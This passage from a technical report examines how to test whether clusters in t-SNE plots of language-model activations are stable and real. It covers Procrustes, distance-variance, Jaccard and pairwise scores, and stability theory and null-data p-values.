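Researchers who look for circuits, the small sub-networks behind a particular model behaviour, have begun to separate sources of variation in a similar way. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested a family of methods that score each connection in a model by how much it contributes to a behaviour, then keep the high-scoring ones. They used three small language models and three standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with a verb that agrees with its subject.

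To measure the effect of the data, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole search on each. Circuits from two different samples had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561, meaning they shared just over half of the connections found in either. To measure the effect of the method, they kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings. In one task, changing how the method combined scores and how it intervened on the model produced a circuit with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.086 to the median circuit. For these methods, resampling the prompts without varying the settings would have missed the larger source of instability.

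When Méloux and colleagues used new datasets from the same generator instead of bootstrap samples, the similarity rose to 0.790, and with paraphrased prompts it was 0.799. They take this to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise. But a bootstrap is supposed to imitate new data, so its circuits should vary about as much as circuits from new datasets of the same size. Either the datasets differed in some other way, or the bootstrap added variation of its own. An analyst using t-SNE can check for this problem by collecting a few new sets of texts and seeing whether their layouts differ from each other about as much as the layouts of half-samples do.

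All these comparisons keep the trained model fixed. Claims about what models of a certain kind learn would need several models trained from different random weights, and the results may not agree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists features that are unstable across seeds among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders. An analyst with several trained models can add the model to the crossed design as another factor and run the same half-samples of texts through each one.

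## Measuring whether the same clusters come back

Crossing half-samples, starts and perplexities produces hundreds of layouts, too many to compare by eye. The analyst therefore needs a score, and the choice matters because the same layouts can look stable by one score and unstable by another.

### Aligning two layouts

t-SNE's loss depends on the layout only through the distances between positions. Shifting, rotating or mirroring a layout changes none of those distances, so two runs can find the same arrangement and still put every point somewhere else. Scale works differently. Because of the 1 in the formula for $q_{ij}$, enlarging a layout does change the loss, so t-SNE prefers a certain size. But that size depends on the number of points and the perplexity, so it usually differs between a half-sample and the full table.

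Procrustes alignment removes all of these differences. Let $y_i$ and $z_i$ be the positions of the same text in two layouts, counting only texts that appear in both. The method looks for the shift $t$, the scale $s$ and the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (sRz_i + t)\rVert^2$$

Subtracting the mean position from each layout takes care of the shift. The analyst then computes the two-by-two matrix $A = \sum_i y_i z_i^\top$ and its singular value decomposition $A = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\,V^\top$. The best $R$ is $UV^\top$, and the best scale is $(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)/\sum_i\lVert z_i\rVert^2$. The error that remains, as a share of the first layout's squared spread, is

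$$E = 1-\frac{(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i\rVert^2\,\sum_i\lVert z_i\rVert^2}$$

The normalized Procrustes distance between two layouts is 0 when they have the same shape and close to 1 when they are unrelated. Studies define it slightly differently. McInnes and colleagues allow shifts, uniform scaling and rotations but do not mention reflections. Without reflections, two mirror-image layouts get a large distance even though they show the same thing.

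*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) uses Procrustes distances to compare UMAP runs on 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 runs for each. The average distance and its spread both varied greatly between datasets. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. The paper compares every run with the first one, so an unusual first run would make all the others look unstable, a problem that comparing every pair of runs avoids.

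After alignment, each point has one position per run, and the spread of these positions shows how much the point moves between runs. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) reports this spread over three seeds. Nylund and colleagues draw it as an ellipse around each point's average position. In one of their plots, the points with the largest ellipses include outliers between two stable clusters.

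### When clusters swap places

In a constructed example, four tight clusters of equal size sit at the corners of a square, at coordinates of 1 and −1. In a second run, the top two clusters trade places, and every cluster keeps the same members. The vertical coordinates are the same in both runs, but the horizontal ones are uncorrelated between them. With one point per cluster, the singular values are 4 and 0 and both sums of squares are 8, so the error is 1 − 16/64 = 0.75. The best alignment shrinks the second layout to half its size, because no rotation makes it fit.

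If two diagonally opposite clusters trade places instead, the error is 0, because a reflection about the other diagonal also swaps them. With three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, a rotation or reflection can undo any rearrangement. The error therefore depends on which clusters moved where, which is irrelevant to whether the clusters came back.

Real layouts behave like this when they start from random positions. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) tested a variant of t-SNE on cells from a lupus dataset with three seeds. From random starts, the major clusters remained recognisable by their cell types, but their relative positions varied. A large Procrustes error between such runs therefore does not show that the clusters are unstable.

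A small error is better evidence, but mainly about large clusters. Most of the squared spread comes from the distances between clusters, so a cluster can split in two without adding much to the error if its halves stay close together.

### Scores based on distances

Layouts don't need to be aligned if we compare the distances between points instead of their positions. DynamicViz, a program by Sun, Ma and Zou (2023), does this. *Dimensionality reduction under scrutiny* (Yang, Tuong and Yu, 2023) describes it as a framework for turning static plots into dynamic ones. The program draws bootstrap samples, lays out each one with the same method, and computes a variance score. According to *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026), the score measures how much the normalised distances between points vary across the layouts.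 Sun, Ma and Zou use it to find unstable points and to compare settings of a method. Because DynamicViz draws with replacement, its t-SNE runs are subject to the problem of copied points.

A simple score of this kind for point $i$ is

$$V_i = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}\mathrm{Var}_b\left(\frac{d_{ij}^{(b)}}{\bar d^{(b)}}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}^{(b)}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in layout $b$, $\bar d^{(b)}$ is the average distance in that layout, and $N_i$ is the set of points to compare with. The variance runs over all layouts that contain both points.

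Suppose the two neighbouring clusters in the square trade places in half of the runs. If $N_i$ contains all other points, the variance score is about 0.03. If every run assigned the points to the four corners at random, the score would be about 0.37. The swap is therefore a small disturbance by the variance score but a near-total failure by the Procrustes error. If $N_i$ contains only the other members of the point's own cluster, the swap has no effect on the variance score.

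A different approach compares all the distances in one layout with all those in another, regardless of which points they belong to. The usual measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of earth. For two lists of $m$ distances, each sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$W = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left|d_{(k)} - d'_{(k)}\right|$$

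The swap gives a distance of 0, which is correct for checking whether the clusters returned. But shuffling all the points among the existing positions also gives 0, even though this destroys every cluster. The score can show that two layouts have a similar overall shape, but not that the same points group together.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative analysis of dimension reduction methods for cytometry by time-of-flight data*, used a stricter version. Their sample had 147,570 cells, which make about 11 billion pairs, so they measured only the distance from each cell to the centre of each cluster. Random shuffling would change this score, because all the centres would move towards the middle of the plot. Two clusters of equal size and shape could still trade places without changing the score. The clusters came from the original data, not the plot, so the score doesn't test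 whether a cluster seen in the plot returns. Wang and colleagues also rescaled each list of distances to run from 0 to 1, so one distant cell can change all the other values.

Hasan and colleagues alter the data repeatedly and check how well each layout represents its own altered dataset, rather than comparing the layouts with each other. This method works even when the altered datasets contain different points. One of their measures, continuity, is high when points that are close in the data stay close in the layout. When they added noise to a Swiss roll of 2,000 points, continuity changed most for UMAP, whose layouts sometimes broke a strip that should have been connected. However, two layouts can preserve neighbours equally well and still divide the data into different clusters, so steady continuity does not show that a cluster came back.

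### Turning a visible cluster into a list of points

To score a single cluster, the analyst first needs to know which points belong to it. A fixed rule can determine this. Outlining the cluster by eye won't work, because the analyst would have to redraw the outline on every new layout without being influenced by the first. One such rule, k-means, divides the points into a set number of groups. Another, DBSCAN, joins points that have enough neighbours within a set radius and leaves isolated points unassigned.

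Each rule can itself create instability. If k-means must return four groups and one real cluster splits, two others must merge or share points. DBSCAN can merge two clusters when a few points happen to form a bridge between them.

Settings that suit the full table may also fail in a half-sample. Suppose the rule ignores groups of fewer than 15 points, and one cluster consists of 20 texts. Only about 2% of half-samples contain 15 or more of them, so the rule counts the cluster as missing in the other 98%, however clearly it appears in the plot. With a minimum of 7, about 94% of half-samples contain enough of its texts. A radius also needs adjusting, because the typical distance between neighbours grows by a factor of about 1.4 if half as many points fill the same area.

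Levine and Domany (2001), in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*, made this kind of adjustment in a test on 200 points along a line. The points formed two groups, separated by a gap ten times the average spacing within a group. The clustering rule joined neighbouring points closer than a threshold. Levine and Domany drew 100 subsamples of 130 points, raised the threshold in proportion to the thinning, and measured how often the subsamples agreed with the full dataset about which neighbours belonged together. Agreement peaked at thresholds of about 4 to 7 times the average spacing, where the rule found the two groups.

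Agreement was also high at both extremes, where the rule put all the points in one cluster or each point in its own. An analyst who picks the most stable setting could therefore get a useless one. It is safer to choose the settings on the original layout, adjust them for sample size, and then keep them fixed.

To see how much instability comes from the rule, the analyst can apply it to a single layout with several reasonable settings. If a cluster's membership changes by a fifth across those settings, a similar change between half-samples gives little information about the texts.

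### Hennig's Jaccard method

Hennig proposed a method in 2007 that scores each cluster separately, because some clusters in a dataset may be very stable while others are not. The clusterboot function carries it out for ordinary clustering, and the same steps work for t-SNE layouts:

1. Apply the rule to the original layout to get a list of clusters.
2. Draw a resample, run t-SNE on it, and apply the rule to the new layout.
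3. For each original cluster, keep only the members that are in the resample.
4. Compute the Jaccard similarity between what is left and every new cluster, and record the highest value.
5. Repeat for all resamples and average the values for each original cluster.

For an original cluster $C$, reduced to its members in the resample, and a new cluster $D$, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J(C,D) = \frac{|C\cap D|}{|C\cup D|}$$

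In a constructed example, a cluster has 200 points, and 126 of them are in the resample. The best-matching new cluster contains 120 of these 126 and 30 other points. The two sets share 120 points and contain 126 + 30 = 156 distinct points in total, so the similarity is 120/156, or 0.77.

If the analyst skipped the third step and used all 200 original members, the similarity would be only 120/230, or 0.52, and the cluster would appear to have broken up. Gardner-Lubbe (2024), in *Bootstrapping Cluster Analysis Solutions with the R Package ClusBoot*, criticises the clusterboot function for penalising clusters in this way. But according to its R documentation, the function reduces each original cluster to the points that occur in the bootstrap sample, which removes the penalty.

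R Documentation also gives thresholds for interpreting the similarities. A cluster with a similarity of 0.5 or less in a resample counts as dissolved. A cluster that averages below 0.6 should not be trusted. Between 0.6 and 0.75, there may be a pattern in the data, but it is highly doubtful which points belong to the cluster. A valid, stable cluster should average at least 0.75, and a highly stable one at least 0.85. The example's 0.77 would be just above the 0.75 threshold, but ten more outsiders in the matching cluster would lower it to 0.72, which is too low for a stable cluster.

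Of these thresholds, only the lowest, 0.5, comes with a theoretical argument, while 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85 are rules of thumb. The R documentation describes 0.5 as having "some theoretical justification" and cites Hennig (2008), *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*. That paper studies how many points must be added to a dataset before a given cluster dissolves, so it concerns added points more than resampling. A similarity above 0.5 also guarantees a unique match if clusters do not overlap, because the new cluster then contains more than half of the original one and no other new cluster can do the same.

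Researchers use different thresholds for calling a cluster stable. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025) found average scores of 0.77, 0.91 and 0.76 for three clusters of Amazon reviews over 200 bootstrap samples, and treats scores of at least 0.75 as confirming that the clusters are stable. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.70, which 11 of its 17 groups of urban areas pass. When a score is as close to the threshold as 0.76 is to 0.75, the score itself is more informative than a label of stable or unstable.

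The thresholds are also too lenient for very large clusters. Suppose a cluster contains 80% of all points, and in the resample the rule puts every point in one cluster. The similarity is still 0.8, which would count as stable. The same failure gives a similarity of 0.1 for a cluster with 10% of the points.

### Splits, mergers and averages

A cluster that splits and one that merges with a neighbour can have the same Jaccard similarity. If a cluster of 126 points splits into equal halves, the best match contains 63 of them and nothing else, so the similarity is 0.5. If the cluster instead merges with a neighbour of the same size, the best match contains all 126 points and 126 others, so the similarity is also 0.5. A split would suggest that the original cluster contains two groups, while a merger would suggest that the border with its neighbour is unreliable.

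Reporting the overlap in both directions distinguishes these cases. In the first, the match contains 50% of the original cluster and nothing else. In the second, the match contains all of the original cluster, which makes up 50% of the match. In the example that gave 0.77, the match contains 95% of the original cluster, and 80% of the match comes from that cluster, so the cluster changed mainly by gaining points from outside it.

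*Robust Clustering of the Local Milky Way Stellar Kinematic Substructures* (2022) uses both overlaps to find groups of stars that move together, and counts a cluster as recovered if both are above 50%. This is a weaker requirement than a Jaccard similarity above 0.5. Two clusters of 100 points each that share 60 points meet it, but their Jaccard similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

Averaging over resamples also hides how much the similarity varied between them. An average of 0.75 could mean the cluster scored 0.75 every time, or that it returned perfectly in half of the resamples and lost half its members in the rest. The second pattern suggests the cluster depends on something that only some resamples contain, such as a particular template. Clusterboot therefore also counts how often each cluster dissolved and how often it scored above 0.75.

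### How often two points fall together

Gardner-Lubbe's ClusBoot program works with pairs of points instead of whole clusters. For points $i$ and $j$, it computes

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ and } j \text{ fall in the same cluster}}{\text{number of times } i \text{ and } j \text{ appear in the same resample}}$$

This doesn't require matching old clusters to new ones. ClusBoot then averages $p_{ij}$ over all pairs within an original cluster and subtracts the average over pairs with one point in that cluster and one in the cluster it mixes with most. The result is 1 for a cluster that always stays together and never mixes with another, and it can fall below 0 if the cluster's points are grouped with another cluster's points more often than with each other.

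The pairs also show which members may not belong in their cluster. Gardner-Lubbe divided 30 psychiatric patients into six clusters and drew 1,000 bootstrap samples. One cluster had five patients, but two of them joined the largest cluster more than 40% of the time. Another cluster had two patients, and the bootstrap showed that they were very different.

Both points of a pair are included in only about a quarter of half-samples, so 100 half-samples give about 25 observations for each pair, and the standard error of $p_{ij}$ can be as large as 0.1. Averages over a whole cluster are more precise, though pairs that share a point are not independent.

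When the data points are tokens, the analyst should count only pairs from different prompts. A cluster of five prompts with 20 tokens each has 4,950 pairs, and 950 of them come from the same prompt. If tokens always clustered with the others from their own prompt but never with tokens from another prompt, the average rate at which pairs clustered together would still be 0.19 over all pairs. Over pairs from different prompts it would be 0, which correctly indicates that the prompts don't form a category.

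Four clusters at the corners of a square show how far the scores can disagree. In the table's first case, two neighbouring clusters swap places, and in the second, every point is assigned to a corner at random. The variance score for the first case is calculated with the swap occurring in half of the runs.

| Score | Two clusters swap | Points shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes error (0 is best) | 0.75 | about 1 |
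| Variance of normalised distances (0 is best) | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Earth mover's distance over all pairs (0 is best) | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity of each cluster (1 is best) | 1 | about 0.14 |
| Share of resamples in which two members fall together (1 is best) | 1 | about 0.25 |

Only the last two scores give a perfect result when every cluster returns and a poor one when none does.

### Why two benchmarks rank t-SNE differently

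McInnes and colleagues tested the stability of UMAP and t-SNE layouts on a million cells with 17 measurements each. They laid out the full dataset and subsamples of various sizes, then computed the Procrustes distance between each subsample's layout and the same cells in the full layout. UMAP was far more stable than t-SNE. With only 5% of the cells, its error per point was lower than t-SNE's at any sample size, including the full dataset.

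That last comparison suggests that much of t-SNE's error did not come from sampling, since two runs on the full dataset use the same cells. McInnes and colleagues used a t-SNE program built on van der Maaten's code. Unlike UMAP, that code traditionally starts from random positions. If they kept the random start, large clusters probably ended up in different places from run to run, which greatly increases the Procrustes distance even if every cluster keeps its members.

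Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite ranking. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from their 147,570 cells and compared each layout with the original using the earth mover's distance. The scikit-learn version of t-SNE was among the two most stable methods, another version of t-SNE was in the next group, and UMAP was in the middle. They attribute t-SNE's stability to PCA initialisation. This is plausible but not certain for the scikit-learn version, because they report using the default settings of release 0.24, which included a random start. If the runs did start at random, the result would be due more to the score, which largely ignores where each cluster lies.

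The two studies differ in their data, resampling scheme and software as well as their scores, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. Atzberger and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they applied several scores to the same text layouts, so any change in ranking between scores is due to the score alone. Across random seeds, t-SNE was best at preserving close neighbours by a large margin, but UMAP was best at preserving the overall arrangement, with t-SNE second.

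Neither benchmark's score would help much in checking whether the split in BERT's ditransitive cluster is real, because the two parts lie so close together that sentences could switch between them with little effect on the overall positions or distances. But if each part had 100 sentences and they switched at random, each part's Jaccard similarity would fall to about a third, well below the threshold for counting a cluster as dissolved.

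## What a stable cluster does and does not prove

If the two parts of BERT's ditransitive cluster had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.95 over a hundred half-samples, the split would clearly not depend on a few unusual sentences. It is less clear whether the score would also be evidence that the activations form two groups. Statisticians have studied that question for ordinary clustering methods, and their results are mostly discouraging.

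### How statisticians define instability

Most clustering methods leave the number of clusters to the user, and a popular way to choose it is to take the number whose clusters change least from sample to sample. As von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, explains, part of the appeal is that nobody has to define what a cluster is. The formal definition of instability for $K$ clusters and $n$ points is

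$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,n)=\mathbb{E}\left[d\left(\mathcal{C}_K(S_n),\,\mathcal{C}_K(S'_n)\right)\right]$$

Here $S_n$ and $S'_n$ are two independent samples from the same population, $\mathcal{C}_K$ is the division into $K$ clusters that the method finds in each, and $d$ measures how much the two divisions differ. A common choice for $d$ is the share of points whose labels differ after renaming the clusters of one division to match the other as well as possible. An instability of 0 means every fresh sample gives the same clusters. Half-samples of one table only estimate this quantity, since they are not fresh samples.

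The usual argument for checking clusters by resampling uses an example of four round clusters at the corners of a square, where only the correct number of clusters gives a stable result. If the clustering algorithm is set to find four clusters, it finds the same four in every sample. If it is set to find two, it cuts the square horizontally in some samples and vertically in others. If it is set to find five, it has to split one of the four, and which one it splits depends on the sample.

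### Wrong answers that are perfectly stable

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that this argument depends on the symmetry of the square. The paper studied methods that minimise an objective, which for k-means is the average squared distance from each point to the nearest of $K$ centres. Suppose the data has three clusters, two close together and the third far away, and k-means is run with $K = 2$. On any reasonably large sample it merges the close pair, because every other division has a clearly worse objective, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong.

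Their main theorem generalises the example. If the objective has a single best solution for the whole population, the instability goes to 0 as the samples grow. With enough data, the objective on a sample is close to the objective on the population, so each sample's clusters are close to the single best division and therefore to each other. The proof does not require the best division to follow gaps in the data.

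By contrast, if the population has a symmetry that turns each best solution into a different one, the method remains unstable however large the sample. With three equal clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle and $K=2$, there are three equally good solutions, and two samples give different solutions two thirds of the time. Real data are rarely so symmetric, so Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability does not show whether the number of clusters is right. They regard the cases where it has worked in practice as exceptions.

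Data without any clusters can also pass a resampling check. For points spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, k-means has a single best solution for every $K$, cutting the interval into $K$ equal pieces. In a constructed example with $K=2$ and $n$ points, the position of the cut has a standard error of about $0.29/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 points, the cut in a half-sample differs from the original by about 0.7% of the interval on average, and each piece has an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.985. Even with 100 points, the similarity is about 0.95, well above the 0.85 that counts as highly stable. R Documentation warns that very inflexible clustering methods may produce clusters that are stable but not valid.

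Ben-David and colleagues proved similar results for two versions of spectral clustering, which groups points using the leading eigenvectors of a similarity matrix. This brings the theory closer to t-SNE, because t-SNE's early exaggeration phase behaves like a spectral method. Their theorems don't cover finished t-SNE layouts, but the same reasoning suggests that t-SNE with a PCA start and plenty of data will produce much the same plot each time, whether or not the gaps in the plot exist in the activations.

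### What happens as the sample grows

Von Luxburg distinguishes two ways clusters can change between runs. Their borders may shift slightly because each sample moves the centres a little. The method may also reach a different solution, either because several solutions are about equally good or because it started from a different point.

The jitter in the borders shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Instability multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$ does not vanish as $n$ grows, and it is larger when the borders run through dense regions, where a small shift moves many points across. Stability therefore gives some information about gaps, but only when the analyst compares results at the same sample size. A fixed threshold such as 0.75 gets easier to pass as the sample grows.

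High instability is also stronger evidence against a gap between clusters than stability is for one. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that the share of the data near the borders of the best clustering limits how high instability can be, so high instability means that many points lie near those borders. The reverse does not always hold. They found examples of stable clusters whose borders cut through dense regions, which can happen if sampling moves the centres parallel to a border and leaves the border in place. Von Luxburg considers such examples artificial and expects that stable borders usually do lie in sparse regions. However, the 2008 paper also shows that without strong assumptions about the population, stability in a finite sample is not guaranteed to be close to the true stability.

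Jumps can also disappear with more data. Ben-David and colleagues describe points spread evenly over two stretches of a line, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With $K=3$, k-means has to cut one stretch in half. If both stretches contain the same share of the population, the two cuts are equally good and the result is unstable. If one contains slightly more, cutting that one is the single best solution, and the result is stable in the limit of infinite data. In a constructed version where the left stretch contains 49% of the population, the best solution cuts the left stretch in about 34% of samples of 1,000 points, 10% of samples of 10,000, and 0.002% of samples of 100,000. Three is the wrong number of clusters at every sample size, but an analyst with enough data would find the result stable.

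With random starts, k-means can keep jumping between different clusterings. Von Luxburg reports a 2009 result by Bubeck and colleagues for k-means with $K=3$ on two well-separated Gaussians on a line. When the starting method places at least one centre in each Gaussian, k-means splits the first Gaussian in about half of the runs and the second in the rest.

Hennig's score can fail to show even this. Suppose the original run split the second Gaussian. In half of the reruns, the same three clusters return, each with a Jaccard similarity of 1. In the other half, the first Gaussian is split and the second is whole, so each original cluster's best match has a similarity of 0.5. Each cluster therefore averages 0.75, which just meets the threshold for a valid, stable cluster. Counting how often each cluster dissolves would reveal the problem, since all three dissolve in half of the reruns.

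Because of such jumps, von Luxburg was more optimistic about stability in 2010 than in the joint paper of 2006. When k-means starts at random, the clusters tend to be unstable if $K$ is too large, but may be stable or unstable if $K$ is too small. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, reply that practitioners choose their starts carefully and keep the best of many runs, so jumps are rare even when $K$ is too large. Resampling a large dataset then produces hardly any jitter either, so every result looks stable. They prefer to add random noise to the data, which moves points across cluster borders in dense regions.

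t-SNE runs that start from PCA rarely jump between solutions, which is the situation Mourer and colleagues describe. Adding noise to the activations is a weaker remedy for t-SNE than for k-means, because most of the noise has little effect on t-SNE when there are many dimensions.

Mourer and colleagues also point out that stability doesn't show whether there is more than one cluster. They therefore add a second requirement, that no cluster in a good clustering can itself have a stable partition. Under this definition, the ditransitive sentences could not count as one good cluster if their two-way split were stable. But resampling would often find a stable split in data without gaps, as it does on the interval, so testing the second requirement takes a perturbation that can make such a split unstable.

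### Stability as a minimum requirement

The case for requiring stability is still strong. If a population contains separate groups and the method can find them, almost every large sample should show them. A cluster that keeps disappearing either doesn't match a group in the population or matches one the method can't reliably find, so its appearance in one plot is poor evidence that it is real. Von Luxburg questions whether the most stable solution is always the best, but is certain that completely unstable solutions should be discarded.

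Real groups can still fail the test. In one of von Luxburg's examples, k-means divides data from three well-separated Gaussians into two clusters. It nearly always merges the same pair of Gaussians when all three have equal weights, but the pair varies when one has 60% of the weight and the others have 20% each. The three groups are equally real in both cases, and the instability comes from dividing them into two clusters.

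A single row can cause the same failure in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues found that one point at the mean could erase the clusters of two high-dimensional Gaussians, even in a table of 5,000 points. If a table contains such a row, about half of its half-samples include it, and the clusters would vanish from those layouts even though the groups are still present in the activations. Random starts can also break up real groups, and a rule for small clusters can miss them in half-samples. An unstable cluster is therefore a reason to distrust the plot, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the category.

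### The same stability for strong and weak separation

Even when a stable cluster corresponds to a real group, its stability can't show how far that group is from the others. This follows from shift invariance, the property that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's affinities unchanged. The conclusion is this report's own deduction, not one of Bergam and colleagues' theorems.

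Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be a table with strongly separated groups, and let $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$ be a shifted version of it, so that

$$\lVert x'_i-x'_j\rVert^2=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+C \qquad \text{for all } i\neq j$$

Now choose any subset $I$ of the rows. The equation holds for every pair in the table, so it holds for every pair in $I$. The subset of the shifted table is therefore itself a shifted version of the same subset of the original. By shift invariance, the two subsets have the same affinities at every perplexity. If t-SNE starts from the same positions and uses the same settings, the two layouts are identical:

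$$Y'_I=Y_I \qquad \text{for every subset } I$$

This covers half-samples of rows, half-samples of whole prompts, and runs that leave out one text at a time. A stability score $T$ computed from the layouts has the same inputs for both tables, so

$$T\left(Y'_{I_1},\dots,Y'_{I_B}\right)=T\left(Y_{I_1},\dots,Y_{I_B}\right)$$

In the earlier example, a shift of 1,000 lowered the silhouette score from 0.5 to about 0.0015, yet each half-sample produces the same layout for both tables, and each cluster has the same Jaccard similarity in both. More half-samples, other perplexities and other random starts don't reveal this difference, because each of those runs also gives both tables the same layout.

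Clustering the activations directly does not necessarily solve the problem. Up to a constant factor, the k-means objective is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{2n_k}\sum_{i,j\in C_k}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

where $n_k$ is the number of points in cluster $C_k$. The shift adds $C(n_k-1)/2$ for each cluster, or $C(n-K)/2$ in total. Every division into $K$ clusters gets the same addition, so the best division stays the same in every subset. An analyst who runs k-means on half-samples of the activations and reports Jaccard similarities has avoided t-SNE's distortions but has still not measured the separation.

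### Where the exact result breaks down

Reducing the data with PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact equality. In the shifted table, each of the $n-1$ principal components keeps the points in the same relative positions, but the sum of squares along it grows by $C/2$. Keeping all the components adds exactly $C$ to every squared distance. Keeping 50 adds only $50C/(n-1)$ on average, which is about 5% of $C$ for 1,000 rows, and the amount varies from pair to pair. The squared distances in the two reduced tables therefore no longer differ by a constant, so the layouts can differ too.

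But removing most of the shift also makes the reduced table look better separated than the activations it came from. A clear, stable plot after PCA may therefore come from activations with a low silhouette score, which fits Bergam and colleagues' experiments with PCA. Using PCA only to set the starting positions has a smaller effect. The shift changes the relative lengths of the two starting axes, so the two tables start from slightly different positions.

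A shifted table needs $n-1$ dimensions, so 2,000 activations with 768 coordinates each can't be an exact shifted copy of a better separated table, though they can come close. The earlier Gaussian groups in 768 dimensions, with centres 10 apart, have a silhouette score of about 0.03. In 10 dimensions, groups with the same variance in every direction and the same distance between centres would score about 0.6. t-SNE should draw two clusters in nearly every half-sample for both pairs, so both would look highly stable. Both pairs are real clusters, but only the pair in 10 dimensions is well separated by distance.

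Bootstrap copies also break the equality, because a row and its copy are at distance zero in both the original and shifted tables, while the shift changes every other distance. A constructed example has two groups of 500 rows, with squared distances of 1 within groups and 4 between them. One row has a copy, and the perplexity is 30. In the original table, the copy gets about 56% of the row's affinity, and the row's own group gets nearly all the rest. After 1,000 is added to the other squared distances, the copy gets about 60%, and each member of the row's own group gets only about 2% more than each member of the other group.

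A bootstrap with copies could therefore blur the clusters in the shifted table and leave them sharp in the original, but it isn't a useful test of separation because copies also blur real groups, such as those in 768 dimensions.

### Resampling compared with scores for a single layout

Liu and colleagues compared DynamicViz with their own perturbation and singularity scores. DynamicViz measures differences between bootstrap layouts, while their scores are meant to identify unstable points within a single layout.

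The two pieces of the Swiss roll that t-SNE split could look stable under resampling, even though the roll is one connected sheet. A connected sheet may be most likely to tear where its points are sparse, and a sparse region will usually remain sparse in a resample. If the tear returns in the same place each time, the distances across it hardly vary, so the two pieces count as stable under a variance score. The perturbation score can still flag a point near the tear, because a slight shift of the input moves that point to the other piece.

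The scores can also favour different perplexities. On one dataset, DynamicViz favoured 20 and the singularity score 25, a difference that would seldom matter. On another, DynamicViz favoured 10 and the singularity score 95, and the layout at 10 contained many false fragments. The second case shows that choosing the perplexity with the least variation can select a fragmented layout. But two datasets, tested by the developers of one of the methods, aren't enough to establish which method is better in general.

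One possible reason is that variance scores are not comparable between layouts of different shapes. In the earlier constructed example, assigning points at random to four tight clusters at the corners of a square gave a variance of normalised distances of about 0.37. If many small fragments fill a disc evenly and each point lands at random in every run, the layout is just as unstable, but its score is better, at about 0.22.

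Fragments are therefore easier to detect by checking whether each one keeps its members than by averaging a variance over all points. The other artefacts also require particular designs, and resampling cannot expose some of them at all:

| Artefact | Does resampling expose it? | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fragments at low perplexity | Usually | Half-samples, with a separate Jaccard similarity for each cluster | Fragments form in arbitrary places, so their members tend to scatter when the data change |
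| Exaggerated gap between overlapping groups | No, though border points may give a warning | Half-samples can show which points change sides | Every run uses the same heavy-tailed formula and draws the gap again |
| Shifted distances | No | No design that relies only on layouts | Every subset has the same affinities as the matching subset of the unshifted data |
| Split caused by the starting positions | Yes, with random starts | Several random starts for each half-sample | The split changes with the start, whereas a PCA start can repeat it every time |
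| Single influential point | Yes | Half-samples, or runs that leave out one text at a time | Layouts with and without the point differ; if many texts have the same effect, nearly every half-sample contains some of them |
| Cluster from one prompt | Yes, if the analyst counts the runs without it | Half-samples of whole prompts, and a count of the prompts in each cluster | Half of the runs omit the prompt, whereas samples of single tokens almost always include some of its tokens |

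## Comparing the result with data that have no clusters

An average Jaccard similarity of 0.86 is above the threshold for a highly stable cluster, but k-means reached about 0.985 on points spread evenly along a line, which have no clusters. The analyst therefore needs to generate null data, which resemble the activations in some respects but contain no clusters of the kind in question, and compare the stability score for the activations with the score that the same procedure gives on the null data.

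### From null data to a p-value

In a constructed example, the most stable cluster in a plot scores 0.86. The analyst generates 99 null tables of the same size as the real one and repeats the whole analysis on each, with the same PCA, half-samples, perplexity, type of start and clustering rule. In 12 of the 99 null tables, the most stable cluster scores at least 0.86. With $B$ null tables, observed score $T$ and null scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$, the Monte Carlo p-value is

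$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}=\frac{1+12}{99+1}=0.13$$

The added 1 counts the observed table as one of the 100. If the observed table came from the same process as the null tables, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among them, so it would be in the top five at most 5% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which calls for such tests throughout interpretability, notes that this guarantee holds for any number of null draws. The number only limits how small the p-value can get. The smallest possible value is about 0.048 with 20 null tables and 0.01 with 99.

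A p-value of 0.13 means that tables without clusters reach a score of 0.86 fairly often, so that score is weak evidence of a real cluster here. It does not mean that the cluster has a 13% chance of being false. The test also takes a lot of computation, since 20 half-samples from each of the 100 tables require 2,000 runs of t-SNE.

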